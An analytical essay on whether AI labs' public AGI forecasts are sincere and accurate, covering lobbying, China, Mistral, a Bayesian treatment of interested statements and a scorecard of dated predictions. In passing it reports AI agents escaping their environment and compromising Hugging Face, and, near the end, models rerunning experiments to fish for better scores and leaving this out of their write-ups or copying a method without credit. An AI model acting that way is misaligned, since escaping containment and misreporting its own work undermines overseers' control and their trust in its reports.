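Labs' forecasts of AGI have changed less than the policies they use those forecasts to support. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By the end of November 2026, he and Greg Brockman were arguing that labs should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Altman expected enormously powerful AI throughout. New evidence may have changed his mind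 about regulation, but each position also suited the politics of the time. ChatGPT had alarmed Congress in 2023, a new administration wanted fewer rules in 2025, and the public was worried again by late 2026.

The labs' written submissions are more specific than their speeches. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to give AI companies relief from the many state bills then under discussion, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It cited the race against China as a reason and described DeepSeek as state-controlled. Anthropic's submission that month said powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and used this timeline to support its requests for government testing of models, tighter chip export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027.

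The two companies have mostly disagreed on state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI didn't, and instead urged the governor to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European agreements. The law required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, but it largely exempted small developers, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Anthropic also opposed the 2025 attempt in Congress to bar states from regulating AI.

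Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is more mixed. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said that an early version was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, a criticism similar to the one Sacks now makes of Anthropic's own bill. After the governor signed a narrower version that December, Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for it while still calling for federal legislation.

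The same divisions appeared in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and raised about $125 million in 2025. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its main donors. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Bores supports regulation but did not always side with Anthropic, and he later criticised the company's leaked bill.

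Brockman's positions are the hardest to reconcile, because he has paid to elect opponents of state regulation and also co-signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. Someone could consistently hold both positions by preferring a single national rule to fifty state ones. But no national rule exists, and state laws are in force or about to be, so in practice his money works against the only binding limits OpenAI faces in America.

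### How Kimi K3 served several arguments

People can cite a strong Chinese model in support of almost any American policy on AI. Supporters of export controls can argue that if Moonshot relied on distillation and banned chips for Kimi K3, as Michael Kratsios alleged, Washington should enforce its existing controls more strictly. Opponents can answer that Moonshot built the model despite the controls. People who oppose any slowdown can argue that the United States should hurry because China is only a few months behind. According to The Washington Post, Trump cited Chinese competition when he rejected the September calls to slow down.

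Amodei wants American labs to slow down but keep their lead, so he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to limit China's access to chips. The bills would help Anthropic commercially by holding back cheaper competitors. They would also make sense to someone who sincerely believed that a slowdown is safe only if China can't use the time to catch up.

The size of the gap matters for this argument. If Chinese labs trail by five months and an American waiting period delays full automation of AI research by two months without affecting them, America still leads by three months. The AI Futures Project thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than any plausible lead. Lifland therefore favours an immediate pause and a deal with China. On that view, a shorter Chinese lag makes negotiation more urgent but doesn't rule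 out restraint.

Some of the lag also depends on American decisions. If Chinese labs learn from American models, an American slowdown would leave them with less to learn from, and the two-month loss in the example would be smaller. Labs have an incentive to say that China is about to overtake the US when they want fewer rules, and that it depends on American technology when they want chip controls.

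### What Beijing rewards

The Chinese government is more interested in using AI than in announcing AGI. Its State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers areas including manufacturing, healthcare and public services, and aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A Chinese lab that wants official support therefore has good reason to talk about AI's uses in factories and hospitals. It can still talk about AGI to investors and recruits, as Alibaba's chief executive does.

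Proposed export controls would also affect what Chinese labs publish. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry listed 23 AI technologies that companies would need permission to export. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not serving foreign users through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

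Such rules favour labs that publish their weights and labs that keep them in China and sell access from there. Installing a closed model in a foreign customer's data centre would be harder, so labs that have kept their largest models closed might lose sales. The rules could also make labs cautious about describing a model as a strategic breakthrough, since that might persuade officials to restrict it. The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so this pressure may be slight.

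Published weights also bring Beijing influence, because foreign companies and governments come to depend on Chinese models. This gives American labs with closed models a reason to describe open Chinese models as a security threat. They may be right, but they would also benefit from losing a competitor that charges nothing for the model itself.

### Mistral and European independence

Mistral benefits from the argument that European governments and companies shouldn't depend on American suppliers, and AGI hardly matters to that argument. Mistral is far behind the frontier, but if buyers want a European supplier, it only needs the best European model, and it has little competition for that.

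The US Commerce Department strengthened this argument more than Mistral could when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June. The order showed that Europeans could lose access to a frontier model because of an American security decision they had no part in. A bank that runs a downloaded Mistral model on its own machines doesn't face that risk. But it could also download Kimi or GLM, which are stronger, so the case for Mistral also depends on distrust of Chinese models.

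Mistral has made the same argument against regulation. In 2023 it lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and the French government argued that such rules would hold back Europe's leading AI companies. In February 2024, weeks after negotiators settled the Act's terms, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in the company. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other business leaders in asking the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years.

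Mistral offers customers real but incomplete independence from the United States. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025, which made more of its ownership European. But Mistral's data centres still run on Nvidia chips, and the US government decides where those can be exported.

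## Do labs believe what they say about AGI, and have they been right?

A chief executive who profits from saying that AGI is near may also believe it, and may still be wrong. Outsiders can judge whether labs are sincere by looking at what their people say in private, what they give up and what they admit against their own interest. This evidence mostly suggests that the labs are sincere. Outsiders can judge accuracy only from predictions whose dates have passed. That record is mixed, because lab leaders have foreseen large changes but have often expected them too soon.

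### Private words

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of its founders' private emails. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, and that someone other than Google should build it first. Musk was a rich potential backer who already feared AI, so Altman had a reason to write this whether or not he believed it.

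A message from September 2017 is stronger evidence. In it, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, told Musk that the terms he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI, and that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Musk was their main funder at the time and they had no product to sell, so they risked their funding by objecting.

Other documents are less flattering. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was right for the moment "for recruitment purposes". In private notes from 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He could want to be a billionaire and also believe in AGI, so the notes don't refute the emails. All these documents show that the founders thought AGI was possible and dangerous, but they are about a decade old,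 so they are weak evidence of what Altman or Brockman privately expects in the next two years.

### Anthropic's two estimates

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report and let the evaluator METR read a fuller private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

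Anthropic was therefore bolder in private than in public, which is the opposite of hype. It had a reason to be modest, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress runs twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. The evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

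In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it. The August sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than two. But the episode shows that an incentive can lead a lab to understate AI progress in public as well as overstate it.

Staff surveys also give some evidence of what people at the labs privately believe. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发* (龙), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic's employees estimated they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI tools. The survey is decent evidence that they find the tools impressive, but poor evidence of the true speedup. METR (2026) examined an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall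 risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that people answering such surveys are often badly calibrated.

METR had good grounds for the last point. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason for caution.

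### What people gave up

A delay is a better test of a lab's beliefs than its spending, because investors supply most of the money, while a delay hurts the lab more directly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic may have given up the chance to become the best-known AI company, though this account comes from Amodei himself and now helps the company's reputation.

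OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents. In the summer, its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI thought its models were hard to contain, but much weaker evidence that it expected AGI soon, because a company without that expectation might also pause after such accidents.

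Individuals have given up more, relative to what they had. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep the shares. Kokotajlo thought AGI could arrive within a few years, and he would hardly have taken that risk if he had privately doubted it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before it listed its shares, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had joined only that year, so he probably gave up most of any shares the company had promised him.

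These cases are better evidence of what the people who left believed than of what the leaders who stayed believe. Outsiders also hear much less from employees who leave because they have come to think AGI is far away, since those employees have no reason to post a warning.

Some corporate actions cast doubt on whether labs believe their own warnings. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act sponsor, argues that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that believed its own warnings might still oppose a badly written bill, but it would need to explain the bill's flaws.

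The people in a company also don't all believe the same things. 龙 quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, describing an AI lab as a mixture of the marketing and legal staff of a trillion-dollar company, researchers who want to build the next model, and people who sincerely worry about the future. An announcement may pass through all three groups before it is published.

### Statements against interest

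On November 10, 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, International Business Times UK reported. The remark is good evidence about Grok 4.8 because it doesn't help xAI win customers, and people rarely invent statements that hurt them. Courts give such statements extra weight for the same reason.

Musk's admission is less useful as evidence about his wider forecasts. He also used it to promote his next model, saying that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. And because his company SpaceX supplies computing to Anthropic, he has less to lose by praising Claude than most rivals do.

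Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, made a similar admission in January 2026. Two days after the company's shares began trading in Hong Kong, he told a conference in Beijing that the gap with American labs might be widening, Bloomberg reported. This was probably unwelcome news to new shareholders, but a Chinese lab that says it is falling behind also strengthens its case for more chips and official support.

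Admissions about safety are harder to explain as salesmanship. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Both men criticised their own employers' readiness, which they didn't need to do to make the models sound powerful.

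Some admissions also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company's internal models were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) cites this as a reason to doubt that labs were hiding breakthroughs. Murati's remark may have been fair when she made it, but three months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

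### Sincere people can share a bias

Most of this suggests that many people at the leading labs mean what they say about AGI, but that doesn't make them neutral judges. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, points out that people who develop AGI are self-selected, because few students train for a career they consider impossible or undesirable.

Even mild selection can greatly increase the share of a lab's staff who expect AGI soon. Suppose that 20 of 100 equally skilled researchers expect AGI within five years, and that 40% of those 20 join a lab, compared with 10% of the other 80. The lab hires eight people from each group. Half its staff expect AGI within five years, compared with a fifth of the full 100, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

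Insiders have one advantage: they see models and failed experiments that outsiders can't. Both this access and the way labs hire make staff more confident than other researchers, so we can't tell from their confidence alone which is responsible. A lab could separate the two effects by asking recruits for a forecast on their first day and again a year later. If the forecasts hardly changed, most of the difference would have come from hiring.

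### How far a statement should move a listener

Bayes' rule shows how much a statement is worth when the speaker has a motive to make it. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a lab would say "AGI within two years" 90% of the time when its evidence supports the claim, and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The statement then multiplies the odds that the evidence supports the claim by

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

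A listener who starts at 30% has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of about 0.64, which is a probability of 0.64 / 1.64, or about 39%. The lab's statement has raised the listener's estimate by only about nine percentage points.

The result depends mainly on how often the lab would make the claim without good evidence. If it would do so 85% of the time, a listener who starts at 30% should move only to about 31%. A listener who thinks the lab would never make the claim without good evidence should be certain after hearing it.

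Silence is more informative in this example. The lab stays silent 10% of the time when its evidence supports the claim and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Silence therefore cuts the odds that the evidence supports the claim to a quarter of what they were, which lowers the listener's probability from 30% to about 10%. The same logic explains why Musk's remark about Grok 4.8 was more informative than an ordinary boast.

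Hearing the same statement from several labs can mislead a listener, because the labs court the same investors and react to one another's announcements. If five labs each decided independently to make the statement, each one would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would take the listener from 30% to about 76%. If the other four would always copy the first, their statements would add no evidence and the listener should stay at 39%. A single outside evaluator with less to gain could provide stronger evidence. If it would report strong evidence 80% of the time when such evidence existed and 20% of the time when it didn't, its report would move the listener from 30% to about 63%.

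### Predictions that someone can check

In the table below, a prediction counts as right if the event happened by the last date the speaker allowed. Hedges such as "may" do not affect the score. A prediction gets no score if its deadline has not passed.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab leaders** | | | |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" is "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Wrong |
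| Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek), July 2024 | AGI in two, five or ten years | July 2034 | No score yet |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | "by the end of this year, we'll have our first drug" designed by AI in trials | December 2025 | Wrong; a year later he gave the end of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong; true at Anthropic about a year late |
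| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" in twelve months | March 2026 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | December 2026 | Right |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" (an internal goal) | September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own account |
| **People outside the frontier labs, and sceptics** | | | |
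| Trent Kannegieter, August 2024 | Scale alone "will not catapult progress to AGI in three years" | August 2027 | No score yet |
| Terence Tao, November 2024 | FrontierMath problems will "resist AIs for several years at least" | About 2027 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | December 2025 | Right, except on very loose definitions |
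| Yann LeCun (Meta), March 2025 | Human-level AI from scaling up language models is "not going to happen within the next two years" | March 2027 | No score yet |

Amodei's forecast about code is the most instructive because it included dates and a number. Fortune (2025) took it to mean 90% of all code produced anywhere, though Amodei said only "the code". No public count covers the whole world, so the fairest test is his own company, where the forecast was most likely to come true. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude's share of the code Anthropic adopted rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. Anthropic puts the figure for September 2026 at more than 90% in its amended prospectus, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026).

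Anthropic thus took well over a year to reach a level that Amodei had expected within six months. In October 2025, Amodei had already said that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at some of its customers. That is hard to reconcile with a figure of just over 80% seven months later, unless he was counting only some teams or measuring something else.

He still deserves considerable credit. When he spoke, AI wrote almost none of his company's code, and many programmers thought the forecast absurd. Anyone who had planned for it would have been much better prepared for 2026 than those who dismissed it. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Europa Press reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, far more than the doubling in pace that METR estimates.

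One of Altman's two correct forecasts is easier to verify than the other. Mathematicians can check the new proofs that AI produced in 2026, including one that an unreleased OpenAI model found for a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it has an automated research intern, because the company set the goal, defined the term and announced that it had succeeded. Altman had also warned that OpenAI might "totally fail", which was more candid than most statements of such goals.

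Musk's forecast was wrong. Liang's range was so wide that it will be hard to prove wrong before 2034. Hassabis's forecast was about a drug rather than AGI, and depended on laboratory work and regulators as well as AI.

Sceptics have done well at predicting that AGI would not arrive by a particular date, but badly at predicting what AI couldn't do. Marcus was right that AGI would not arrive in 2025, but anyone who predicts "no AGI this year" every year will be right until the year it arrives. Tao, a mathematician who uses AI in his research and had no product to defend, expected AI to take several years to solve the FrontierMath problems. By September 2026, AI had solved nearly all the problems even in the harder set that Epoch AI added later.

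Kannegieter was answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted AGI as soon as 2027 while raising an investment fund based on that prediction. Kannegieter argued that language models couldn't reason, noting that the best model had scored 43% on the ARC puzzles, compared with a human average of 84%. Within five months, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. Kannegieter's forecast about scale may still hold, but it has an escape clause like those he complained Aschenbrenner used. He ruled out AGI "without additional innovation", and labs have since changed how they train models, so if they reach AGI, he could attribute it to those changes.

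The table is too small to rank the speakers, and the forecasts were not equally difficult. It does suggest that lab leaders' forecasts of specific skills are worth taking seriously, but that the skills tend to arrive later than predicted.

### Why Amodei and Hassabis disagreed at Davos

In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis discussed AGI together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei said that a model might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. He expected models that were good at coding and research to build better models, which would speed up further progress. Hassabis kept to his earlier estimate of about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

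They had access to broadly similar models and knew the same published research, so they mostly disagreed about how far success in coding carries over to other fields. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs. Hassabis argued that natural science is harder to automate, because someone may have to make a compound or run an experiment to test a prediction. He also thought that models still could not come up with the right question, and doubted whether AI could improve itself without people involved.

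Each man's view fits his work. Coding is Claude's main market, and Amodei could see engineers at his company who had stopped writing code themselves. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes and runs a drug company whose first trial was already late. They also had different goals in mind. Amodei's "powerful AI" works through a computer, while Hassabis wants a system with the full range of human mental abilities, including scientific creativity.

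Their incentives differed too. Anthropic was raising money from investors, while Google pays for DeepMind out of its profits. That difference alone would lead us to expect the earlier date from Amodei, but so would the difference in their work, so we can't tell from their disagreement how much money mattered. Both men had held roughly these positions for at least a year. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as capable as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or perhaps four years, and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

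In its White House submission that month, Anthropic gave a date of late 2026 or early 2027, which is at or before the start of the range Amodei gave when speaking. The two are consistent if the company gave officials the earliest plausible date and Amodei gave the likely ones, but an official who read only the submission would have inferred a shorter timeline.

### People with less at stake

The most quoted evidence against the labs is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Salvaggio reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The results were published in March 2025 and are now dated. The question was also about current approaches rather than timing, so a researcher could have given that answer and still expected AGI by 2030 from a new approach.

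Older surveys show how much the answers depend on the wording. Kannegieter cites a survey of 2,778 researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, in which they gave even odds of AI automating all human labour only in the 2100s. Their median date was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation, but 2047 when it was about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The two events should come fairly close together, so a difference of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. A year earlier, the median date for the question about tasks had been 2060.

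People with less at stake aren't necessarily accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, and AI specialists how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. Experimental models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In late 2025 the institute's newer expert panel gave a median 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble its fastest scenario, in which AI outdoes any human programmer and does years of research in days or weeks. The panel answered before AI's mathematical results of 2026.

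Some independent forecasters now expect faster progress than Hassabis did at Davos. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

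The AI Futures Project has been unusually open about its record. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario full of dated predictions. Ten months later, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. Like the lab leaders, the project had predicted progress too early, but it published the score itself. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

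The November forecasts are less independent of the labs than they look. Their largest source was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone (about 2^0.8). Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong.

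The measurement is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks on it, reviewing internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other labs' models. Anthropic told METR that it removed evidence from the published version to avoid helping competitors. That reason is plausible, but forecasters who changed their minds because of the report were relying on evidence they couldn't see, about a company with a stake in the answer.

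### Can AI do the research itself?

Most short AGI timelines assume that AI will soon take over AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested part of that assumption (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. The models had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from the first idea to the final write-up.

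Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs. Claude Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own.

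Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they would invent the method. They still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially copying the method without credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

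The test compares the models with a single paper, and a research team would normally let people steer the models. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, because a lab can move twice as fast when AI writes the code and runs the experiments, even if people still choose the ideas and check the results. The test counts against the claim that AI can already replace the researchers, and the misleading write-ups mean someone has to check the AI's work carefully, which uses up part of the time it saves.

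*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models on more ordinary tasks, taken from the work of Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. Epoch AI could not test the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have in-house.
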